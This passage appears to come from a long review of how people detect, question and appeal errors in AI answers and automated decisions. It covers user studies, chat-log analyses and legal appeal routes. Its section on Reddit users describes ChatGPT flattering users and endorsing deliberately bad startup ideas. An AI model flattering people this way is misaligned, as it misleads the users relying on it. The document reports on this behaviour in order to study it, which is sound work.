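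The failure on deception shows the main risk of splitting up a question. When asked to check a conversation for suspicious behavior by an AI, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's surface topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A chatbot could likewise split the ibuprofen question into dose, timing and whether to take it with food. The woman might answer every part correctly without anyone mentioning warfarin.

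### Making people stop and check

Cognitive forcing, which uses obstacles to slow users down, is a common remedy for skimming. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that the obstacles in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's 2021 experiment included checklists and timers. The 200 crowdworkers did better with these obstacles than with explanations when the simulated AI was deliberately wrong, but they disliked using them. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told the magazine that professionals may accept such friction when the stakes are high, while consumers usually abandon tools that require it.

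Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) brought the method up to date by applying it to the plans that AI systems now show before or alongside their work. They gave 214 people plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. After a first look, people did one of four things:

- chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed
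- named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed
- did both
- clicked "Proceed"

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = .008), but neither differed significantly from no prompt. The assumptions group also had the lowest under-reliance, though not significantly, so there is no sign that the prompt merely made people suspicious.

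In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). This analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, so the two conflict, although Ghosh and colleagues call them consistent. The tasks with planted faults also come out as easier than the others, whereas they were harder in the raw data. The analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback, which would explain both reversals. If so, the assumptions prompt did beat having no prompt. Until someone checks the data, the safest conclusion is only that it did better than the what-if prompt in the raw results.

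Even that comparison may not show much about which kind of thinking works best, because the prompt about assumptions also gave people specific material to check. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step of the plan, and people could choose from them, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template. For the ibuprofen answer, "This assumes that you take no other medicines" would be an excellent hint, but people would benefit mostly from the information in it rather than from thinking about assumptions.

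Neither prompt measurably increased overall workload. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but they over-relied on the AI more often with both than with only the assumptions prompt.

Thinking-box, described in KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), prompts people to check an answer line by line. The prompts come from a list of common patterns of error and give no verdict on whether a line is true. In a study of 16 people who tried different versions, the prompts made them significantly better at filtering out distorted claims. Using the prompts also took more time and mental effort than having a model judge the answer. KAIST says the tool fosters lasting habits of checking, but only a later test without the prompts could show that.

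Friction is least useful when people spend the effort on operating the interface. One of Chen and Gero's designs made people hold down four keys to see a reply, another hid the reply after 15 seconds, and a third rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. The 15-second limit and the word minimum each added more than three times as much frustration as drafting a tentative reply. One participant got around the word minimum by typing repeated letters. People could click through a badly designed critique panel just as easily.

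### Showing less at first

The established remedy for too much text is progressive disclosure, which means showing the essentials first and the rest on request. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) applies a related rule, "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand", to a tool for specialists who check thousands of AI explanations of pictures. The specialists start with charts of quality scores, narrow the set, and then open single cases to see the picture, the explanation and the evidence for each score.

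Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used both this tool and a spreadsheet-style version. With the tool, they found more possible problems and felt they understood the scores better, though some preferred the simpler version for focused inspection. The higher count is encouraging, but the charts could also have made people more willing to flag things.

Two of the scores show why a short summary needs careful selection. One is the share of an explanation's claims that the picture supports, and the other is the share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions. Similar scores for the ibuprofen answer would be 100% on the first, because all three reasons are true, but only 50% on the second if there were six relevant considerations, including the warfarin. Hossain and colleagues added the second score because the first can't detect omissions, although a person or program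 still has to decide what is relevant.

Chen and Gero tested extreme brevity with a chatbot that replied one sentence at a time. People sent it an average of 6.0 messages, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot, and their accuracy at later recognizing their own sentences rose from 63% to nearly 100%. One participant asked for the advantages of nuclear power, then its disadvantages, then ways to overcome them. This is close to what a designer would want, since the user asked for the other side.

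With progressive disclosure, the first layer should include anything that could change the decision, even if it makes the summary longer. For example, an explanation of the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin should show the risk of serious bleeding immediately, but can leave the mechanism for users who click for more detail.

### Warnings that spread doubt

The simplest remedy is a warning, and it is also one of the easiest to misjudge. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people for two logic questions from a law school admission test and two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. The four groups saw:

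- ordinary advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an argument that left the answer for the reader to work out

The first two rows below are from Bo and colleagues, with their figures for rejecting wrong advice converted to acceptance rates. Sensitivity and response bias use the same formulas as before. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice.

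| | Ordinary advice | Reminder | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance, but people also followed less of the correct advice. It mostly made them more doubtful. One reason may be that the colors marked words to which the model had given a low probability (below about 37% for red and 61% for pink). A true statement can contain such words because it could be phrased in several ways, and a false statement can contain none. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw ordinary advice, and said it made them less confident.

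The reminder worked better on these questions, since people followed more right advice and less wrong advice. It was the only change that significantly improved the balance between the two (p = .04). But Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the improvement did not appear on the bean estimates. The reminder took almost no extra time, so it is easy to test further, though its effect may wear off with repetition.

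Leaving out the answer produced general doubt on the bean estimates, making people much less inclined to follow any advice, good or bad. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, people followed 91% of good advice and 85% of bad advice in the ordinary version. When they had to do the last calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad barely changed (sensitivity went from 0.30 to 0.26). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate.

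People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On the logic questions, it rose more when they followed bad advice or ignored good advice than when they chose correctly. A warning that appears only when users say they are unsure would therefore miss many cases that need one.

### Study methods worth borrowing

These experiments measure what people accept but often don't show why. Ghosh and colleagues asked 12 other people to think aloud as they worked. Five went first to the draft and only four to the plan. One didn't know how to start checking until the assumptions prompt led them back to a step that relied on information missing from the source. An acceptance rate alone would not show this, but 12 people are too few to establish how common it is, and talking may make them more careful than usual.

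A Wizard-of-Oz prototype lets researchers test an interface before anyone builds the system behind it. A hidden person plays the part of the software. For example, a pharmacist could write the critiques while participants believe a model is producing them. If even the pharmacist's objections don't help people reject bad answers, a better model probably won't fix the critique panel. If they do help, researchers can use them as the standard the model has to reach. Researchers need to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

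Seeded errors give researchers a known fault to look for, but how they plant the faults affects what a study can show. Ghosh and colleagues used a different kind of fault and a different task for each faulty plan, so their study can't show which kind people miss most. Su and colleagues prepared sound and flawed passages for every source and varied which ones each person saw, which makes it less likely that the effect of an easy topic will be mistaken for the effect of the interface.

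Diaries can show how users' behavior changes after the novelty wears off, and would be most useful for finding out when people stop reading a warning or start clicking through a prompt. For a couple of months, users would note each answer they doubted, what they did about it and whether the doubt proved right. People can't record errors they never noticed, so researchers would need to compare the entries with a sample of the chatbot's answers.

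Designers could use participatory design for appeals, in which the people affected help design the system. The woman with the sore knee might want a button marked "I never had this scan" beside the entry in her file. The insurer's clerk might want the complaint to arrive with the file attached, and a case worker would know which people give up halfway. Researchers could then plant errors in fictional files and count how many people get them corrected. This would directly test whether people can contest the output, though the company could still refuse to let anyone reverse a decision.

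### A test for a self-critique panel

A study could combine these methods to test a panel that shows a model's self-critique beside its answer. The main question is whether the critique's content helps, or whether any paragraph expressing doubt would have the same effect.

Each participant would judge 24 answers to everyday medical questions, 16 right and 8 wrong, and receive a small payment for each correct verdict. Four of the wrong answers would contain seeded errors, including omissions like the missing warfarin, and the other four would contain mistakes the model made by itself. Both kinds are necessary because Tsui found that models catch very few of the mistakes they have made and left uncorrected, so using only seeded errors could make self-critique look better than it is.

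Researchers would assign people at random to three groups, all running at the same time and seeing the same answers:

- **No critique:** the answer and its usual explanation.
- **Self-critique:** the same text, plus the model's own account of possible faults.
- **Placebo critique:** the same text, plus a passage of equal length and similar tone with doubts that would fit almost any medical answer, such as that people differ or that guidance can change.

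The researchers would freeze all the text in advance and leave in any mistaken objections, since real users would see those too. A pilot should check that the placebo seems as serious as the real critique. If the placebo reads like legal small print, people will skip it, and the comparison will overstate how much the model's critique helps.

Researchers would report sensitivity as the main outcome, along with response bias and the four underlying counts. People would also say what was wrong with each answer they rejected, to separate those who found the fault from those who were only suspicious. Researchers should split the results by whether the critique identified the real fault. When the critique missed the fault, a list of minor doubts might reassure people that someone had checked the answer.

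After the session, people would rate how much control they felt and whether they could have reached a different verdict from the AI's. These ratings shouldn't be the test of whether the panel works, but a panel that improved sensitivity would still need changing if it made people feel pressured.

A month later, everyone would answer new medical questions using ordinary drug leaflets, without AI, and judge a few passages containing planted errors. If the self-critique group did worse than the group without critiques, the panel might have replaced people's own checking. Researchers would need to report how many people in each group did not return, since those who found the panel tiresome might be the least likely to come back.

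About 125 people per group would be enough for the main comparison, giving an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. This assumes people accept about 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that verdicts by the same person are only weakly correlated (0.1). Comparing seeded errors with the model's own errors would take more people, as would the follow-up if many dropped out.

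If the real critique and the placebo both made people more suspicious but neither improved sensitivity, a short warning would have the same effect with less reading. If the real critique improved sensitivity more than the placebo did, its content would have helped. The designer would then have to decide whether the improvement was worth the extra reading time, so the researchers should record that time for every answer.

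## Surveys and usage records of how people check AI answers

Participants in most of these experiments knew they were there to judge answers, and some earned money for judging them correctly. Surveys, browsing records and chat logs give some idea of what people do when no researcher has asked or paid them to judge answers. Most users say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but the records contain far fewer visible checks. Neither kind of evidence shows whether explanations make people more likely to challenge an answer.

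### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. Three of the five authors work for Google, which sells generative AI, and the other two work for the Ad Council Research Institute.

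Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers. Most people therefore don't need a warning label to learn that chatbots can be wrong, but they may not suspect the particular answer they are reading.

An open-ended survey question asked whether people check the results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 13% said they always check. The 669 people who reported checking make up 45% of the whole sample, since many of the others don't use generative AI.

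About a quarter of the 890 said they compared the answer with another source, usually a search engine or website. Some opened the sources the AI listed, and a few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. Others checked the answer for tone, grammar or relevance, which is useful for an email but wouldn't reveal a false claim about a drug.

Many people checked because they had caught AI mistakes before, or because they would be responsible for the result at work. Another 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when errors are hard to spot. The advice on ibuprofen, for example, looks normal.

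People who didn't check often said that the task was unimportant or that checking would defeat the purpose of a quick answer. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the system. That is reasonable if they keep asking the same kind of question, but accurate answers about recipes are little evidence that the system will be accurate about drug interactions.

Kelley and colleagues also showed people sample statements about AI and had them highlight the words they liked or disliked. People liked reminders to double-check and invitations to give feedback, and they disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. The paper advises companies to:

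- avoid repeating vague warnings, at least to regular users
- tell people how to check results
- remind them that they can report errors
- describe what the company does to make the product safe and accurate
- describe how the product is improving

The advice on how to check answers is the most useful, and some respondents asked for it. But the exercise measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them catch errors. Telling users that a product keeps improving is popular and good marketing, but it might well lead them to check less, so it would need a separate test before anyone recommended it as a safety measure.

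### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

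The researchers got this figure by looking at the next page each person visited. They reran the searches in April to recover the summaries and collected up to three source links from each. This method misses people who opened a fourth source or came back to one later, and some people may have seen a different summary from the one collected in April. The true figure could therefore be somewhat higher than 1%, but opening sources is probably still uncommon. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, 119 of 308 people opened at least one link while answering eight questions.

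People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%). These differences could reflect the kind of search rather than an effect of summaries on checking, since Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words and only 8% of those with one or two. People probably want a website when they type a shop's name, but may only want a sentence in reply to a full question.

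Skipping the source is also sensible when little depends on the answer. The 1% doesn't measure over-reliance, because the records don't show which summaries were wrong or which ones people acted on.

### What the chat logs contain

Companies that run chatbots can see whether users question an answer in the conversation itself. To protect privacy, they can have a language model read the conversations and report only totals.

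For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to check 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for each of 11 behaviors. Three of the behaviors involve evaluating what Claude wrote. The table also compares conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code, with those in which it didn't.

| | All conversations | With an artifact | Without |
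|---|---|---|---|
| User identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| User questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| User checks facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

The sample included only conversations with several exchanges. It excluded people who stopped after one answer, so the rates across all conversations are probably lower.

People who had Claude produce an artifact, such as code, gave it more instructions but evaluated the result less. Anthropic suggests that a polished artifact may look as if it needs no checking. But it also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less in these tasks, or that people may test the artifact elsewhere, for example by running the code.

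Users were also more likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier replies (17.9%) than where they didn't (3.2%). Anthropic acknowledges this is only a correlation, but still advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. The advice is fine, but the gap is weak support for it, because someone who questions an answer has, almost by definition, not accepted the first reply and moved on.

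The classification is uncertain. The rates were stable across days and six languages, but consistent classification errors could also produce stable rates. Anthropic also describes questioning the model's reasoning as asking the model to explain its rationale, so the 15.8% may include people who were curious as well as people who had spotted a flaw.

In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that companies release only the data they want the public to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford told her that no independent source exists to corroborate that data.

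A pilot program at Anthropic partly addresses this complaint. Three outside groups investigated their own questions, each using a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and were free to publish unflattering results. A Stanford lab found that people usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it verbatim. This suggests that they read it, but someone can rewrite every sentence of an answer without correcting its mistakes.

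In early results from an Oxford lab, users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed with them. This makes objections hard to interpret when they are simply counted. If Claude correctly told a user to avoid ibuprofen and she argued, the count would treat her the same as someone who had caught an error.

The outside groups never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. A question like "How did the user fail to check the answer?" could easily make such failures seem more common than they are. Anthropic dropped one set of the Oxford lab's results because it strongly suspected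 that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

### Looking for uncritical acceptance

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, work at Anthropic.

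Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risk of at least one kind appeared in roughly 5% of conversations about health and 8% of those about relationships, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, people asked the AI to write a message, seemed to send it mostly unchanged, and came back for the next one.

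Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that people had acted against their values. Some people had sent a message that Claude drafted and later said it didn't sound like them. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following the advice may never return to say so.

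In the check on the classifier, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all conversations except those that people rated severe. Claude can also recognize a false belief only if it has accurate information on the subject. If it made the same mistake about ibuprofen as the chatbot, it would probably treat the answer as helpful and the user as satisfied.

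User ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a thumbs-up may just mean that the user liked the answer.

### Habits that users have worked out

Some users check AI answers for flattery and have developed ways to catch it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT community, dated July to December 2025. They read the material for recurring themes and used word lists to estimate how common some of the themes were.

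The simplest sign users mentioned was constant praise, such as ChatGPT calling every question excellent. Some users compared ChatGPT's answer with one from another chatbot, a search engine or a book. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer followed their tone. One person deliberately proposed bad startup ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

Testing a chatbot with a bad idea is clever, but the test also needs a good idea, because a chatbot that criticizes everything would pass on the bad idea alone. Comparing two chatbots' answers is most informative when they disagree, since matching answers can contain the same mistake.

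Some people tried to get franker answers by writing standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or by asking what they were overlooking. Others skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot, or stopped using AI for personal matters. An instruction to challenge everything has the same weakness as a critic that always finds a fault.

One user recommended neutral questions. If they felt unwell after eating a banana, they would ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, without mentioning the symptom or asking whether the banana was an allergen. This hides the answer they expect, but it also leaves out relevant information. It would be better to say that they felt unwell after eating a banana and ask what might explain it, without mentioning allergies.

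Self-selected posts can't show how common these habits are or whether they work. People who never notice flattery don't post about it, and Noshin and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general population. They estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions, but their search terms included general words such as "letter" and "attitude", so the figure is very rough.

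People who notice flattery don't always resist it. Some posters valued the reassurance, especially during a mental health crisis or when they had nobody else to talk to.

### Why the sources disagree

Part of the gap between the survey and the records arises because the survey counts people who sometimes check, while the records count individual conversations or searches. If every user visibly checked a fact in 8.7% of conversations, about 84% would have done so at least once after 20 conversations and could truthfully say that they sometimes check. This difference explains less of the gap for source links. People in Pew's data who saw AI summaries made about 24 searches each that produced one during the month. If everyone clicked a source in 1% of those searches, only about one in five people would have opened any.

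Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, probably accounts for some of the rest. Checking sounds responsible, and respondents were asked about it after questions on how often AI gets things wrong. But the pressure to claim they check can't have been overwhelming, since a quarter of respondents said they rarely or never do, and one gave laziness as the reason.

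The records also miss many checks. Most of the methods people described to Kelley and colleagues take place outside the chatbot, and a private doubt about an answer, unlike a formal appeal, usually leaves no record. If the woman reads "yes", closes the app and phones her pharmacist, the log ends with the chatbot's answer, just as it would if she took the ibuprofen. Her silence could mean that she agreed, stopped paying attention, or decided the answer was useless.

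None of these studies both graded each answer independently and tracked what the user did with it, so they can't measure over-reliance, under-reliance or sensitivity. They also can't show the effect of explanations, because none of them varied the explanations while keeping everything else the same. Even a drop in questions after a company added explanations would be ambiguous, as it was in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

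A provider could test how explanations affect what people do with AI answers by randomly giving some consenting users explanations and others only answers. A day later, it could ask them what they did with a particular answer. Experts who don't know which version each user saw could judge whether that answer was right. The follow-up would still rely on memory, but it would include checks made outside the AI product, such as a call to a pharmacist.

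## Legal rights and appeal records

Formal appeals leave a better record than private checks because they document a date, a reviewer and an outcome. Most appeals come from people who are the subject of a system's decision, such as a woman whose insurer refused to pay for her knee scan. Her chances of success depend on what the law lets her demand and whether the person who reads her complaint can change the result.

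### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a decision rests "solely on automated processing" and affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) entitles them to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision. (It covers decisions based on a contract or on consent. If a law authorizes the automated decision, that law has to supply its own safeguards.)

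The word "solely" could exclude many people. The insurer's clerk approved the refusal, so the insurer can say that a human decided. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court narrowed this exclusion by holding that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The woman could argue by analogy that the clerk merely approved the model's recommendation, but she would need evidence of how the clerk worked.

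The main ruling on what a company has to explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which didn't match the decision to refuse her.

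An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. An expert there proposed giving her the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced over twelve months, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

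The Court of Justice found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company has to explain concisely and in plain language which data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because most people couldn't understand it.

According to the Court, it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual might show CK how to get a contract next time, but not whether this refusal was a mistake. The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data. That right is probably more useful to the woman with the sore knee, because her file lists a scan she never had.

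Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise because it lets someone other than the company check whether the explanation is true. But the process is slow. The ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

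### A newer right that has hardly started

The EU's AI Act adds another right for some decisions that humans make with AI. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. For private health insurance, it mentions risk assessment and pricing but not individual claims, so the right may not cover the refused scan.

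Article 86 doesn't itself give anyone the right to have a decision reversed. The European consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanations must still be good enough to let people challenge decisions. According to an article published by the research program AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so it should matter most when a human was genuinely involved in the decision.

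Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, didn't change that date, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission told member states that under its original proposal, Article 86 would have no practical effect while those rules were postponed. The final law has the same structure, so the right is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

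Some people may wait longer, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030. On that wording, a bank that never significantly changes the design of its old scoring model may never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86. Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

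### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American credit law is narrower but more routine. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the lender's minimum score isn't enough. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a model decided, so she doesn't have to prove that the process was automated.

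If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy, which is a good way to find wrong data, and dispute any errors. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate. But neither law makes the lender reconsider, so even an applicant who gets her file corrected may have to apply again.

The stated reasons are also more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. The applicant denied a loan of 1,344 by the decision tree might read that the amount she requested counted against her. She wouldn't learn that the tree would have approved a larger loan, which was her best evidence that something was wrong.

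### Appeals against social media platforms

The best public figures on appeals come from social media, because of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user why, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

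*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures include decisions by both human moderators and software. Still, tens of millions of reversals show that people will use an appeal that is free and easy to find.

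Platforms left about 115 million contested decisions unchanged. The five dispute bodies compared in the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions in total. Well under one in a thousand of the unchanged decisions therefore seems to have reached an outside reviewer, although the reporting periods differ.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. The first four rows below come from the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The last row is calculated from the centre's statement that it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time when it could review the content.

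| Stage | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Received | over 24,000 |
| Eligible | over 12,000 |
| Decided by the end of March 2026 | over 10,000 |
| Decided after seeing the content | nearly 3,000 |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | about 1,700 |

In most of its decisions, then, the centre never saw the post or account in question, which makes its overall overturn rate hard to interpret. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), the centre overturned more than three quarters of the platform decisions it reviewed in its first ten months. But it often ruled for the user when a platform supplied no details, as reported in the news story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, so some of those reversals show only that the platform didn't respond.

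YouTube supplied no content to the centre, which decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. The users had a right to appeal, but most of their disputes did not get a decision.

Speed is less of a problem, since the law normally allows 90 days and the centre's average had fallen to a few weeks by August 2025. However, even when users win, platforms often don't carry out the ruling. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that where Meta had responded, it had carried out only about half of the rulings against it, or around 100 cases. TikTok had responded in 20 cases and carried out the ruling in half of them.

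### From refusals to reversals in health insurance

American health insurance provides more complete figures, for decisions much like the refused scan. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance mainly to people aged 65 and over, often require patients to get permission before treatment. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee documented that the largest of these insurers had used automation and predictive software in decisions about care after a hospital stay. The figures below cover all requests for permission and don't show which decisions involved an algorithm.

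The numbers of requests and refusals for 2023 come from KFF, a health policy research group. KFF also found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. The other figures follow from these.

| Stage | Number in 2023 | Per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 49.8 million | – |
| Refused in full or in part | 3.2 million | 1,000 |
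| Refusals appealed | about 374,000 | 117 |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | about 306,000 | 96 |

Insurers normally have 30 days to decide such an appeal, or 72 hours when waiting could seriously harm the patient. Given the 82% reversal rate, an appeal is probably worthwhile for anyone whose insurer refuses a scan, but that rate doesn't mean 82% of refusals were wrong.

Suppose every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal involved a correct refusal. We would then know that 96 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong and 21 were right. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all of those were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong.

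The same reversal rate can result from very different error rates, depending on who appeals. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, people must have appealed 48% of the wrong ones and under 3% of the sound ones, so they would have been very good at recognizing a mistake. If 800 were wrong, people must have appealed about 12% of the wrong ones and 11% of the sound ones, so they would hardly have been able to tell the difference.

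A good explanation should change these two appeal rates, leading more people with wrong refusals to appeal and fewer people with sound ones, much as a good explanation of a chatbot's answer raises sensitivity. A change in the total number of appeals wouldn't show this. A higher reversal rate wouldn't either on its own, because people with weaker but valid cases might have given up.

A reversal doesn't always prove a mistake either. The doctor may have sent records that the insurer hadn't seen, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Appeals also provide almost no information about wrong approvals, since patients have no reason to challenge them.

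A lawsuit filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 confuses the two rates. It alleges that a model called nH Predict has a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed refusals end in reversal. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals tested about two refusals in every thousand, and the error rate for the rest is unknown. (The company has said that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage.)

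Finding the real error rate would require a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. Independent doctors could review 400 of them and estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. They could do the same for approvals. These reviews wouldn't cost an insurer much, and regulators could reasonably require them.

### What blocked challenges to Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had a right of appeal for years, but it didn't stop a basic error. From 2016, the welfare agency used software to compare the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where people didn't supply detailed pay records, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the year to calculate a debt. This was simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it produced a conclusion about each person, and the agency acted on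 it.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and issues a demand for repayment.

The first obstacle was a lack of reasons. Early letters asked people to confirm their income but didn't make clear that the system would average it if they didn't reply. Someone who received a debt notice could see that the amount looked wrong, but not why.

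The burden of proof was a bigger obstacle. The agency didn't have to show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. People had to prove their earnings themselves, often with payslips several years old from employers that might have closed. Many paid because they couldn't find the documents.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, which could cancel a debt. From March 2017, one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The government didn't appeal those rulings to the tribunal's higher level, and the agency kept using averages. Decisions at Carney's level weren't published, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them.

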